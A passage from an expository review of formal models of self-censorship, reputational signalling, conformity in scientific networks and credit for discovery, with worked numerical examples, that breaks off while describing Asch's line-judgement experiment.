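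At *w* = 1.1 the formula gives shares of about 36 and 14 per cent. Complete silence is now an equilibrium as well, because the first honest person to say B would lose 1.1 and nobody values honesty at more than 1. Silence and 36 per cent are stable, while 14 per cent is a tipping point. If slightly more than 14 per cent speak, suspicion falls and others join them until the share reaches 36 per cent. If slightly fewer speak, suspicion rises and people drop out until nobody speaks.

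Above *w* = 1.125 the number under the square root is negative, and only silence remains.

| Weight on reputation (*w*) | People with evidence for B who say so | Chance that a B-speaker is the disliked type | All speakers who say B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 33% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 1.1, candid outcome | 36% | 58% | 34% |
| 1.1, silent outcome | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| Above 1.125 | 0% | 100% | 20% |

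Two towns with the same residents and evidence could therefore differ completely in what people say. The change can also be sudden. At *w* = 1.125, a quarter of those with evidence for B speak, and any further rise silences them all. Lowering *w* to 1.1 would not by itself get them speaking again, because silence is stable there too. *w* would have to fall below 1, when the most honest people would speak even if everybody took them for the disliked type.

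Nobody in the illustration tries to silence anyone. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, study the contrasting case of an authority that punishes dissent and adapts its policy to limit both dissent and the burden of punishing it. They find that for any population, some policy leads to total self-censorship. A visitor could not tell from silence alone whether an authority was enforcing it or the residents were keeping it up themselves.

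### The chance of persuading anyone

People may also speak up to change minds, a motive the illustration leaves out. Loury added it in *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, his February 2026 Arrow Lecture at Stanford. He imagines an adviser who learns that a stigmatised conclusion is correct. Whether she says so depends on how likely she is to persuade her audience and on what she will suffer if they mistake her for a bad person when she is only reporting what she found.

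Loury gives the model entirely in words, but a simple inequality captures it. Let persuading the audience be worth *V* to her and have probability *π*, and let misclassification cost *C* and have probability *m*. She speaks if

*πV* > *mC*.

With *V* = 10, *π* = 0.3, *m* = 0.2 and *C* = 10, the speaker's expected gain from persuading people (*πV*) is 3 and her expected punishment (*mC*) is 2, so she speaks. Loury argues that a polarised audience is harder to persuade, which lowers *π*, and punishes more severely, which raises *C*. If *π* falls to 0.1 and *C* rises to 20, her expected gain is 1 and her expected punishment is 4, so she stays quiet even though her knowledge hasn't changed.

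He adds that most public statements reach several audiences at once. A professor's interview remark may reach students, donors, journalists and future employers, and he thinks the risk depends on the harshest of them. The penalty can also last, because a person once classified as bad finds it hard to recover. His remedies follow from the inequality. Anonymity and due process reduce the harm of misclassification, and structured debate may improve the chance of persuasion. For research on racial inequality, he suggests standing units that publish causal findings under the institution's name and make no policy recommendations, so that no single author bears the blame.

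Loury doubts that a community can free itself from pressure to conform merely by declaring that it welcomes dissent. He sits on an advisory board of the University of Austin, launched in 2021 to promote fearless inquiry. He recounts a Politico report of resignations there and of critics who said that dissent had become difficult, though he hopes these concerns are unfounded. He argues that a group founded to oppose an orthodoxy acquires a new audience with its own expectations. He thinks institutions do better to reward people for sound methods, whatever conclusions they reach.

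The lecture is less convincing about listeners. Loury says that silence comes to signal caution, but also that observers hear little dissent and wrongly infer consensus. Listeners who understood why people were quiet would not make that mistake. Perhaps some understand and others don't, but Loury needs to specify which listeners do, because the harm silence does depends on it.

### An adviser whom events prove right

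In *Political Correctness* (2001), Stephen Morris asks whether reputation could silence even a person who doesn't care about being liked. His example is a social scientist who advises a policymaker on affirmative action. She is not a racist and shares the policymaker's aims, but she has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policymaker will think it more likely that she is a racist and will discount her advice on other questions. She therefore has a reason to give bad advice now so that he will listen to her good advice later.

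In the formal version, the right answer to a question is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The adviser receives a hint that is usually correct. A "good" adviser wants the listener's decision to fit the truth, while a "bad" one wants him to lean towards 1 regardless. The listener hears her message, decides, learns the true answer, revises his opinion of her and then consults her about a new question.

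Suppose that her hints are right 75 per cent of the time and that the listener begins by thinking it equally likely that she is good or bad. Suppose too that good advisers report honestly and bad ones always say 1. An adviser who says 0 then proves that she is good, even if the answer turns out to be 1. If she says 1 and turns out to be wrong, the probability that she is good falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If she says 1 and turns out to be right, it becomes

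(0.5 × 0.75)/(0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 0.43.

Although the adviser told the truth and events confirmed it, her reputation is lower than when she began, because a biased adviser would have said the same thing. Morris proves that saying 1 lowers her reputation in every equilibrium in which her advice conveys any information.

This seriously weakens the hope that vindication will reward people who tell unpopular truths. The councillor who doubted her town's stadium needed a good enough chance that people would find out she was right and remember it. Morris's adviser loses by speaking even when she is certain that they will find out. However, her listener already knows how accurate her hints are, so being right can't show him that she is competent. It might do so in a community that was unsure whom to rely on. Even then, people might not speak candidly. Morris cites earlier work by Scharfstein and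 Stein in which managers who want to look clever sometimes say what everyone expects.

An adviser's reputation matters because it gives her influence. Suppose she is being consulted for the last time and no longer has a reputation to protect. If the listener thinks she is 50 per cent likely to be good, a message of 1 raises his estimate that the answer is 1 from 50 to 58 per cent. If he thinks she is 90 per cent likely to be good, it raises his estimate to 70 per cent. So when later questions matter enough compared with the present one, a good adviser is tempted to say 0 whatever her hint. The listener expects this and gives less weight to a 0, so a false 0 does less damage to his decision, which tempts her further. Meanwhile, saying 1 harms a bad adviser's reputation more and influences the listener less. In the end, he learns nothing from either kind of adviser's message.

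An adviser's wish to distinguish herself from bad advisers can make it impossible for her to do so. Morris also finds that honest advice is certain to break down only when the current question matters little compared with later ones. Concern for reputation therefore does the most damage when honest advice is worth least, although many small losses could still add up.

The result depends on the listener fearing bias in one known direction. If he thought the adviser equally likely to be biased either way, neither answer would make her look more biased and she could be honest, at least when there are only two possible answers. With more answers, advisers would tend to cluster in the middle. If she valued honesty for its own sake, as people in the illustration do, communication would be less likely to collapse completely. If she could prove afterwards what hint she had received, concern for her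 reputation could make her honest. Morris also assumes that the listener cannot promise to reward accuracy, and says that a listener who could make such a promise generally would. Communities that want unpopular truths might therefore ask members to show evidence that others can check, or commit in advance to rewarding those who prove accurate.

### Which opinions reveal a person's values

Morris models a single expert, while *Acceptable Discourse* (Golman, 2021) models a community whose members all judge one another. They gain esteem when others think they have the right values, and satisfaction from saying what they really think, more so when they are confident of it. Each person's opinion depends on her values and her beliefs about the facts.

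In Golman's example, a person supports affirmative action only if she cares about racial equality and believes that minorities face discrimination. An opponent may lack the values or disagree about the facts, and listeners can't tell which. If many egalitarians oppose the policy openly, listeners can attribute a newcomer's opposition to her view of the facts, but if they all hide their opposition, she looks like a racist. The same community may therefore settle into a tolerant norm or a strict one. Under the strictest norm even the racists express support, unlike the disliked type in the illustration, who never hide.

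Golman finds only one possible outcome when either the right values or the right factual belief would be enough on its own to make someone follow a practice. His example is a religious practice that people follow either because they are devout or because they expect God to punish those who don't. Anyone who openly rejects the practice shows that she is not devout, however many others reject it too. People still have a reason to conform, but it does not get stronger as more people do.

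Golman's theory helps explain why people lose friends over some factual beliefs and not others. He says that people tolerate disagreement about the safety of nuclear power plants more easily than a belief in racial differences in intelligence, because the belief about race reveals more about a person's values. The contrast is less reliable than he suggests, since views on nuclear power also signal people's politics in some countries. His theory can account for that only if someone separately establishes which beliefs reveal values in which places.

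Golman's most surprising result is that people feel less pressure when more of their neighbours have the approved values. In the illustration, suppose the disliked type falls from 20 to 10 per cent of speakers. At *w* = 1.1, the share of people with evidence for B who say so in the candid outcome then rises from 36 to about 75 per cent, although complete silence remains possible. Listeners in a town with almost no racists have little reason to think a critic of affirmative action is racist. For the same reason, he expects a war hero to feel freer to criticise foreign policy than an immigrant whose patriotism people might question.

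Dissenters thus have a motive to insist that hardly anyone holds the bad values and to give a factual reason for their opinion. Golman cites an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues in which such a reason reduced the stigma of donating to an anti-immigration campaign. He then extends the model to private belief by allowing people to persuade themselves of whatever lets them sincerely express the approved opinion. Because he assumes this motivated reasoning, other evidence is needed to show whether status changes what people believe in this way.

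### When listeners can correct for distortion

Listeners who expect flattery can correct for it. Employers know that people exaggerate in letters of recommendation, so they may read mild praise as a warning. In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2024) asks when this correction works.

In Braghieri's model, a speaker holds a private position on a numbered scale and announces a number. She gains esteem when listeners estimate that her true position is high, but misstating it causes her psychological discomfort that grows with the size of the misstatement. She gains more from esteem if she cares more about her image, if the topic is more sensitive and if more of her usual audience will hear what she said. Everyone tells the truth when these pressures are weak, but some people announce a more approved position than the one they hold when the pressures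 are strong enough.

Suppose everyone adds 2 to their true position when stating it on a ten-point scale. A listener who knows this can subtract 2 and learn what each person thinks, provided nobody's true position is 9 or 10. Now suppose half of the speakers add 2 and the other half add nothing. An announced 8 could come from a person at 6 or a person at 8, and the listener cannot tell which, even if he knows how many people exaggerate.

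Braghieri proves a general version of this contrast. If people differ enough in how much they care about their image, any misreporting loses information. If they all care equally, there can be equilibria in which they misreport but listeners can still work out their true opinions. Equal concern doesn't guarantee this, because people with different views may all make the most approved statement, which he calls pooling. He uses "scrambling" for the confusion between honest speakers and exaggerators. Scrambling can reverse the apparent order of people's opinions, which pooling never does. For example, someone at 6 who reports 9 appears more enthusiastic than an honest person at 8.

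Listeners can recover all the information only if there is spare room at the top of the scale, and this result fails a standard test for implausible beliefs among listeners unless some of them take statements at face value. Real communities probably contain both people who hardly care what others think and people who care a great deal, so some loss seems likely wherever people misreport. The size of the loss has to be measured by experiments such as Braghieri's with Californian students. Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure* reports that those students' public statements were 30 to 50 per cent less informative than their private ones.

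Social pressure can occasionally make statements more informative. Two people with the same opinion may use words differently, one saying "agree" and the other "strongly agree". If concern for their image happens to cancel this difference, listeners learn more from what they say in public. Braghieri shows that this is possible but does not suggest that it is common.

### Elite prestige and the range of acceptable views

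In *Political Correctness and Elite Prestige*, Hauk and Ortega (2023) show that widening the range of acceptable opinions could discourage candour. They place opinions along a line and treat everything up to some limit as acceptable. A person beyond the limit can state her view or retreat to the nearest acceptable one. Retreating is more painful the further she has to move, while candour harms her more when many others have retreated. People just beyond the limit therefore tend to retreat, and people far beyond it tend to speak.

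Moving the limit from 3 to 6 lets everyone in between say what they think. But a person at 8 now has to shift what she says by only 2 places instead of 5 to get within the limit, so she may decide to conform. In the simplest version of the model, the number of people who speak honestly still rises, unless the community moves to a different equilibrium.

The result can change when Hauk and Ortega add an elite that represents the acceptable views. If the elite behaves well, those views gain prestige, and dissenters have more reason to retreat to them instead of stating their own opinions. When many people retreat, the elite's misconduct is harder to detect. Widening the range of acceptable views at first reduces the number who retreat, which exposes misconduct and gives the elite a reason to behave better. This then attracts more dissenters to the acceptable views. If people care enough about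 how the elite behaves, fewer of them end up stating their own opinions than before the range widened.

Hauk and Ortega compare the model with a 2016 survey of 1,904 Americans. Respondents were more likely to call political correctness a serious problem if they saw their values as further from those of various social groups, or if they thought successful people mainly serve themselves. Both patterns fit the model. However, people who distrust elites may complain about political correctness for many other reasons, and the survey question did not measure whether anyone hid a view. Hauk and Ortega also assume a penalty for speaking when others conform, whereas Loury and Golman explain that penalty by what listeners infer about the speaker.

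### What the models assume and cannot show

Most of these models assume that people already have a private opinion and keep it. In *Understanding conformity*, Bernheim and Exley contrast such theories with ones in which social influence changes people's tastes, and note that economists mostly discuss the first kind. The assumption may fail over a long enough period. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) presents a model in which lasting stigma discourages people from forming independent views, so that eventually they have few opinions to hide. If that happened, lifting the stigma would not immediately reveal many suppressed opinions.

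The models also assume that listeners know roughly how many people hold each view and how much speakers care about their reputations, but real listeners may know neither. If listeners overestimate how common the disliked type is, they will be too suspicious of honest speakers, who will then have good reason to fear their judgment. Most of the models also assume that everyone has the same audience, unlike network models.

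The illustration also omits admiration, which matters more for the question of status. In it, saying B can only lower a person's reputation, but a real dissenter may lose one group's respect and win another's. In his lecture, Loury recognises this in the dispute over whether Israel committed genocide in Gaza, where using the word brings rewards in activist circles and suspicion in others. If the illustration included such rewards, people might say B without evidence for it. Dissent would then increase, but listeners would not necessarily learn more from it.

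A signalling model also cannot show that a particular community is hiding its opinions. Nearly everyone in a town might avoid making a claim because they fear for their reputations, or because they have looked at the evidence and think the claim is false. Loury lists moral preambles and vague appeals to "complexity" as signs of self-censorship, but a person may open with a moral statement because she means it, and some questions are complex.

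### The case for some pressure

A listener who never judged speakers by what they said would be easy to exploit. Morris identifies three effects of judging them this way. Biased advisers may moderate their advice to protect their reputations, and the listener may learn whom to distrust, both of which help him. But good advisers may also shade their advice, which harms him.

Listeners benefit from judging advisers if good advisers stay honest despite the reputational pressure. But if the pressure is so strong that all advice becomes uninformative, good and bad advisers sound alike, and listeners can neither learn from the advice nor tell which advisers are good. A moderate concern for reputation can therefore be better for listeners than either none or a great deal. The right amount depends on how common biased advisers are and how much each decision matters, so Morris's model doesn't give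 a figure for any real community.

The trade-off is different in the illustration because the disliked type never change what they say. With no pressure, one B-speaker in three belongs to that type. If pressure stops everyone else from saying B, all B-speakers do, so a listener knows whom to avoid. But he learns nothing about the evidence, since people who found it favourable to B now sound the same as those who did not. That trade-off could suit someone choosing a babysitter, who mainly needs to know about character, but it would be a bad one for an engineer trying to find out whether a bridge is safe.

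Pressure may also limit the spread of harmful opinions. In Golman's model, more people privately adopt an opinion when the norm tolerates it, so a community that stigmatises racist opinions may end up with fewer people who hold them. The same process can protect a popular falsehood. Golman's example is the American debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when people who correctly doubted that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction risked seeming unpatriotic.

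In a 2021 draft, Braghieri notes that some information, such as instructions for making simple bombs, is better not spread, and that the paper measures only the harms of political correctness. Loury (1994) also leaves open when restraint does more good than harm. Social pressure is probably easiest to justify when a statement reveals a lot about the speaker's intentions and little about the world. It is much harder to justify when honest people often find evidence for the unpopular view, because the pressure then silences those people.

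## Models of conformity and credit in whole communities

A person who distorts the truth to please her audience also affects people she never meets, because her listeners pass on what she told them. Most signalling models cover only the first audience. Philosophers and computer scientists have built other models in which members of a community gather evidence, watch one another and settle on an answer over many rounds. In some, people earn rewards for agreeing with their neighbours, and in others for making discoveries.

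### Scientists who want to match their colleagues

In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made the student doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands. About 10 per cent of the clinic's patients had been dying of childbed fever, compared with 3 to 4 per cent at the clinic next door, where midwives trained. The death rate fell sharply, but other doctors refused to adopt the practice. Weatherall and O'Connor (2023), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, use a simulation to ask whether wanting to act like one's colleagues could cause this kind of failure.

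Their simulated scientists choose repeatedly between two actions, A and B. B works slightly more often, for example 55 per cent of the time instead of 50, but nobody knows this at the start. In each round a scientist tries one of the actions, sees her own results and those of her neighbours in the network, and updates her estimates of the two success rates. She also gains by acting as her neighbours do. If *a* of them chose A in the last round and *b* of them chose B, she expects A to bring her

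*k*(*a* − *b*) + her estimate of A's success rate,

and B to bring her *k*(*b* − *a*) plus her estimate of B's. The number *k* is the weight she puts on conformity.

Weatherall and O'Connor ran this model about 10,000 times for each value of *k*, with ten scientists in randomly drawn networks. When *k* was zero, everyone came to believe in B and use it in 96 per cent of runs. When *k* was 0.1, the whole group ended up using B in only 55 per cent of runs and A in 44 per cent, which is little better than chance. Agreement in behaviour was also a much weaker sign of agreement in belief, since all ten scientists acted alike in 99 per cent of runs but also agreed privately in only about 16 per cent.

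The formula shows why the effect is so large. A scientist whose nine colleagues all use A gets a bonus of 18*k* for joining them. At *k* = 0.1 the bonus is 1.8, and since success rates only run from 0 to 1, no evidence could persuade her to switch. At *k* = 0.0005 the bonus is 0.009, which a real difference of 0.05 easily outweighs, and the group does as well as it does without conformity. The fall to 55 per cent therefore shows what happens once approval can outweigh any possible evidence, and isn't evidence that real scientists care that much about approval.

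Conformity does more harm when there are more options. At *k* = 0.5, groups found the best of three actions 34 per cent of the time, the best of four 25 per cent and the best of five 19 per cent, about as often as if they had picked at random. Without conformity, they found the best of five more than 88 per cent of the time. Conformity does less harm when B is much better than A, which fits Hanson's expectation that people care more about accuracy when mistakes are costly.

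The pattern of connections also affects how often scientists settle on B. With *k* at 0.1, scientists arranged in a circle, each with two neighbours, settled on B in 87 per cent of runs. Adding one person in the middle who is connected to everyone cut this to 57 per cent. On a circle, a scientist at the border between A-users and B-users has one neighbour of each kind, so the pressures to conform cancel and she follows the evidence. The person in the middle has more influence than anyone else but is also under more pressure.

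Two tight groups joined by a single link often stayed divided, with one group using the worse action, A, indefinitely. The scientist at the link could see B's results and learn that it was better, but she kept using A to match her own group, so the others never saw B tried. Weatherall and O'Connor compare this private dissent to that of Charles Maitland, a Scottish physician of the 1720s who had overseen a successful smallpox inoculation in Turkey but hesitated to perform one in front of his British colleagues.

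The historical cases have other possible explanations. Weatherall and O'Connor acknowledge that Semmelweis's colleagues may have found his theory too implausible to accept on his evidence, or distrusted him as a quack. The simulation shows only that conformity could have produced their refusal.

### A model in which the truth wins eventually

Mohseni and Williams (2019), in *Truth and Conformity on Networks*, reach a much more hopeful result. They imagine Roman citizens discussing whether Caesar or Pompeia is the better candidate. A citizen's payoff for naming a candidate is

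α × the probability she gives to that candidate being better + (1 − α) × the share of her neighbours who have named the same one.

Citizens range from those who care only about honesty (α = 1) to those who care only about fitting in (α = 0). If all of a citizen's neighbours have named Caesar, she will name Pompeia only if she gives Pompeia a probability above 1/(2α). She needs to be 62.5 per cent sure at α = 0.8 and 83 per cent sure at α = 0.6, and at α = 0.5 or below she will never name Pompeia.

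The other citizens can't see how she weighs truth against conformity (her α), but they know she makes this trade-off. When she contradicts all her neighbours, they conclude that she is unusually honest and has strong evidence, and no other statement changes their minds as much. Loury's listeners judge dissenters less favourably because they worry that a speaker has bad values. Mohseni and Williams's citizens don't have this worry, so dissent only makes a speaker more credible.

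Mohseni and Williams prove that such a community will, with probability one, eventually believe the truth and say so, whatever the shape of the network. Weatherall and O'Connor's scientists can stay wrong forever, mainly because conformity can cut off their supply of evidence. A Roman citizen receives fresh private evidence before she speaks, even if everyone around her is saying the same thing. There is always some chance that the next speaker cares about almost nothing but the truth, in which case her statement will carry some of that evidence to others. Weatherall and O'Connor's scientists learn about B only when somebody uses B, so once they have all conformed to A, they learn nothing more about B.

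One of Weatherall and O'Connor's variations supports this diagnosis. They let scientists sometimes ignore their colleagues and act on their private beliefs. When scientists did this rarely, little changed, but as they did it more often, the groups became more likely to reach the truth because people kept trying the unpopular action.

Mohseni and Williams's proof also requires that evidence can, in principle, be strong enough to overcome any doubt short of certainty. The people in their model know how common conformists are, so they can discount agreement by the right amount. People who took every statement at face value could mistake agreement among conformists for independent testimony.

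Learning may also take a long time. In simulations lasting 100 turns, conformity slowed learning in every network, and most of all in a star, where one central person is everyone else's only neighbour. The circle did best. When a community is close to agreement, one dissenter on a circle frees both of her neighbours to say what they think, whereas in a fully connected group nearly everyone still faces an overwhelming majority. In both models, when people want to conform, having fewer connections helps them reach the truth.

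### Learning agents on real networks

Both models use small, artificial networks and give people fixed rules for choosing. Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, instead let up to 1,000 software agents learn by trial and error how to behave. Each agent can guess that the answer to a question is 0, guess that it is 1, or say nothing. It may have a noisy private hint, and it sees its neighbours' previous guesses. In each of 20 rounds it receives

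α × accuracy + (1 − α) × agreement.

A guess scores 0.1 for accuracy if it is correct and −0.2 if it is wrong. It also scores 0.1 for matching a neighbour and −0.2 for contradicting one, averaged over all neighbours. Silence scores 0.

The three networks came from real data. One linked 1,000 users in the machine-learning community on the social media platform Bluesky, and another linked 475 members of the US Congress on X, formerly Twitter. The third used GPS records to link 37 Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania when they came within two metres of each other. Only the Hadza network's links changed from round to round.

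Accuracy dropped sharply when α fell below about 0.3 on the Bluesky network and about 0.45 on the Congress network. Below those points, both did worse than the Hadza network, although the Bluesky agents received about four times as many private hints in total. Seier and colleagues also built a Bluesky network of only 37 users, and it did worse than the Hadza network at every value of α, so size alone does not explain the Hadza advantage. They think changing contacts expose agents to more first-hand information, which makes it harder for one well-connected agent to spread a mistake.

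Seier and colleagues also trained each agent to produce a private estimate of the answer, and counted an agent as lying if it publicly guessed the opposite. They give no figures for the share of liars, but their plot shows that very few agents lied when accuracy had more than half the weight. Lying became more common in conformist populations, especially on the two social media networks. In one run at α = 0.2, most agents in one cluster of the Congress network gave the wrong answer even though most of them privately had the right one. This preference falsification arose even though no agent had any reason to want the others to be wrong.

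Conformity slightly helped the Hadza network when contacts were infrequent. An agent that cares only about accuracy stays silent unless it is at least two-thirds sure, because the penalty for a wrong guess is twice the reward for a correct one. The reward for agreement encouraged unsure agents to guess, so more agents gave the right answer, particularly in the early rounds. This benefit disappears in those rounds if silent agents are left out of the count, so conformity got more agents to answer without making the answers more reliable. More answers could still help a band that has to decide quickly where to hunt.

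Seier and colleagues conclude that agents with "80% conformity", meaning α = 0.2, best match people on Bluesky. They measured how much attention each simulated agent learned to pay to each neighbour, compared this with how often real users liked one another's posts, and chose the α that made the two patterns most similar.

This is weak evidence about how much people conform. A like can express friendship or amusement, and the data don't record what anyone believed or whether they misstated it. Simple formulas based only on the shape of the network fitted the likes nearly as well in some cases, so a good fit doesn't require conformity. The model also failed to reproduce the pattern in Congress, which Seier and colleagues attribute to motives it leaves out, such as political influence. Even if the fit were perfect, the 80 per cent would be the weight the formula gives to agreement, not how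 often people conform.

Copying is most likely to help when people have good independent information but can't show it to one another. In a 2010 model by the philosopher of science Kevin Zollman, each person gets one private hint, states an opinion and from then on adopts the majority view among her neighbours. Weatherall and O'Connor explain that this often makes people more accurate because it pools their independent hints. The scientists in Weatherall and O'Connor's own model gain little from copying because they can see each other's results directly.

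### Credit for being first

Scientists may also want credit for discoveries, which gives them a reason to avoid crowded lines of research. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990) considers what happens without that motive. A passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Research Motivations and the Division of Cognitive Labor* imagines chemists in 1787 choosing between Lavoisier's chemistry and the older theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. At noon on 23 April, an experiment by Lavoisier shifts the support for the old and new theories to 0.49 and 0.51. Every rational chemist backed phlogiston before the experiment, and soon afterwards every one of them backs Lavoisier. Each chemist is reasonable, but at any given moment they all work on the same theory, even though the other is almost as promising.

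Kitcher's remedy is to let scientists pursue personal credit. They would then take up plausible ideas that others had neglected, because fewer rivals would be competing for credit there. The same post compares this to a market in which self-interested people spread their effort across ideas roughly in proportion to how promising each one is.

In an invented example, ten researchers are looking for the structure of a molecule. Approach X is right with probability 0.6, and otherwise approach Y is. If *n* people work on the right approach, they find the answer with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), and each is equally likely to be first and take all the credit. If *n* people work on X, each therefore wins the credit with probability 0.6/(*n* + 1).

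| Researchers on X | Researchers on Y | Chance that the community finds the answer | Chance of credit for each person on X | Chance of credit for each person on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 55% | 5.5% | – |
| 8 | 2 | 80% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 6 | 4 | 83% | 8.6% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 6 | 82% | 12.0% | 5.7% |

If all ten work on X, the likelier approach, the community has a 55 per cent chance of success. But the first person to move to Y raises her own chance of credit from 5.5 to 20 per cent. Others follow until six are on X and four on Y, when nobody can gain by switching. This division also gives the community its best chance of success, 83 per cent.

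The result depends on credit going only to the winner. Suppose instead that everyone who worked on the successful approach received full credit. A researcher would then have a 55 per cent chance of credit if she worked on X alongside nine others, but only a 20 per cent chance if she moved to Y alone, so everyone would stay on X. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses this kind of reasoning to explain why science rewards only the first person to make a discovery, however close the others were. A second discovery adds little for society, so it makes sense not to reward it.

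Credit for being first can keep a plausible minority view alive, but an unlikely one needs a larger reward. Suppose X is right with probability 0.9 and Y with probability 0.1. The community would do best with two people on Y, which would give it an 87 per cent chance of success. But a researcher alone on Y has only a 5 per cent chance of credit, compared with 8 per cent if she joins the other nine on X. All ten therefore choose X, and the community's chance falls to 82 per cent. If a discovery made through Y earned three times as much credit, exactly two people would choose it.

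Motives other than credit could also divide the work well. A researcher who cared only about whether the community succeeded would move to Y too, because moving raises its chance of success from 55 to 74 per cent. Like the credit-seeker, she would need to know what her colleagues were doing. In *The Credit Economy and the Economic Rationality of Science* (2018), Zollman compared how well science does when scientists want truth, credit or both. In many situations, though not all, it does best when they want both.

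Kitcher's argument is about what people work on, not what they say. A chemist can spend years on Y while openly saying that X is more likely. But if she has to defend Y to get funding, she has a reason to exaggerate its promise. An arrangement that spreads effort well may therefore still reward misleading statements.

### Paying less for popular answers

In *Optimising Collective Accuracy Among Rational Individuals in Sequential Decision-Making with Competition*, Mann (2022) applies a similar idea to stated opinions. In the model, people choose between A and B one after another. Each person has a private hint and can see every earlier choice, and the majority choice counts as the group's answer.

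Suppose 25 people are each right two-thirds of the time when they rely on their own hints. If they chose independently, the majority would be right about 96 per cent of the time. If they instead choose in turn, see earlier choices, and are each rewarded only for being right, later choosers sensibly follow earlier ones, and each person becomes more accurate on average. But when the first few people are wrong, others follow them too, and sometimes all 25 choose the wrong answer. The majority is therefore wrong more often than if everyone had chosen independently.

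Mann restores independence by dividing the reward for a correct answer by *q*/(1 − *q*) each time somebody chooses it, where *q* is the chance that a person is right on her own. If *q* is two-thirds, each choice halves the reward. Suppose three people have chosen A and one has chosen B, each following a private hint. The evidence from their choices favours A by 4 to 1, but a correct A now earns one-eighth of the full reward and a correct B earns half, which favours B by 4 to 1. The two effects cancel, so the next person does best to follow her own hint.

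The penalty does not need to be exact, because a range of weaker and somewhat stronger penalties also improves the majority's accuracy. This range is wider for easier questions and larger groups. A very strong penalty makes the majority less accurate than no penalty, because people start choosing unlikely answers for the larger reward. Forecasters who want to stand out face a similar temptation. Rewarding people for joining the majority always makes the group less accurate.

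The improvement makes individuals less accurate, since each person is now right only as often as she would be alone. That is acceptable if the group acts on the majority's answer, as a committee does, but it would be a bad arrangement for doctors who each treat patients according to their own answer, because a third of them would choose the wrong treatment.

Mann suggests that promotions, research funding and reputation could work in this way, and mentions Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who won a Nobel Prize for linking a bacterium to stomach ulcers. But the reward must depend on being right. If originality were rewarded regardless of accuracy, people would look for any opinion nobody else had taken. Political pundits, for example, compete for attention and are seldom held to a prediction that could prove them wrong. Mann also assumes that people's private hints are independent and not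 systematically misleading. If everyone had read the same mistaken textbook, people who followed their own hints would all reach the same wrong answer.

### Credit for publishing more

Kitcher and Mann both assume the community can recognise a correct answer. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, examine what happens when laboratories earn credit for publishing new findings, true or not.

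Their laboratories test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. A careful laboratory makes fewer mistakes but completes fewer studies. If *W* is the chance that a study detects a real effect and *e* is the effort put into it, the chance of "detecting" an effect that does not exist is

*W*/(1 + (1 − *W*)*e*).

With *W* = 0.8 and *e* = 75, this false-positive rate is 5 per cent, the usual standard in many sciences. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, the laboratory would confirm 80 of the 100 true ones and 45 of the 900 false ones, so 36 per cent of its discoveries would be false. If effort (*e*) fell to 1, the lowest level in the model, the laboratory would confirm 600 of the false ones, and 88 per cent of its discoveries would be false.

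In the model, old laboratories periodically close and new ones open, copying a successful laboratory's methods with small variations. Laboratories that take less care publish more, so newcomers copy them and effort declines. Nobody cheats or deliberately lowers standards. A community that judges success by the number of publications can therefore end up with poor methods even if every scientist wants the truth.

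In Smaldino and McElreath's model, laboratories could repeat one another's studies, and the penalty for a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate was 100 times the reward for a new finding. Even with this penalty, replication slowed the decline in research quality but didn't stop it.

Another invented example shows how such a large penalty can fail. A careful laboratory publishes one finding a year, which has a 10 per cent chance of being false. A hasty one publishes three a year, and half of its findings are false. Each finding earns 1 unit of credit, and each false finding has a 2 per cent chance of being exposed, which loses the laboratory 100 units. On average, the careful laboratory earns 0.8 units a year and the hasty one earns nothing. But after ten years, about three-quarters of hasty laboratories will have escaped exposure and will have 30 findings, while the careful laboratory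 will have ten. If newcomers copy whoever has the best record, they will usually copy a hasty laboratory that was lucky.

### When status-seeking serves truth in the models

In these models, status-seeking serves truth when only a correct answer can earn credit. Kitcher's researchers must find the molecule's structure, and Mann's choosers receive nothing until the right answer is known. Both models therefore assume that people who are right will be vindicated, which the councillor who doubted her town's stadium could not count on. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, laboratories receive credit before their results are checked, if they are checked at all.

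Credit for a correct answer also has to fall as more people choose it, or people will crowd onto the one most likely to be right. Somebody has to keep testing the unpopular option, or the community may never discover its mistake. Wanting credit can motivate someone to do this, but only if the credit outweighs the disapproval she faces in the meantime.

Kitcher's model leaves out this disapproval, but it is easy to add to the example of the ten researchers. If the prize is worth 10 and anyone who works on Y loses 1 in her colleagues' esteem, the first person still gains by moving to Y, because her expected credit rises from about 0.5 to 2. The second would raise hers only from 0.6 to 1.3, which is less than the esteem she would lose, so nine people stay on X and the community's chance of success is 74 per cent instead of 83. If anyone who works on Y loses more than about 1.5 in esteem, nobody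 moves and the chance falls to 55 per cent. A community can therefore offer a generous prize for discovery and still lose most of the prize's benefit by disapproving of people who try to win it with an unpopular idea.

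## Laboratory experiments on group pressure and group norms

A model of conformity has to specify how much weight people give to agreeing with others. Experimenters can measure something like that weight by putting a person among people who give a wrong answer and counting how often she gives it too. A few have also changed what the group expects of its members, which is as close as a laboratory comes to testing Henderson's claim about local norms.

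### Asch's lines

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, the social psychologist Solomon Asch (1956) tested 123 male students at three American colleges. Each sat in a classroom with a group of other students, all of whom were working for Asch. The experimenter put up a card with one vertical line and another card with three, and everybody in turn said aloud which of the three matched the first. In 12 of the 18 rounds, Asch's helpers all chose the same wrong line, which was 0.75 to 1.75 inches too long or too short. The real participant sat second to last, so he heard almost everyone else's answer before giving his own.

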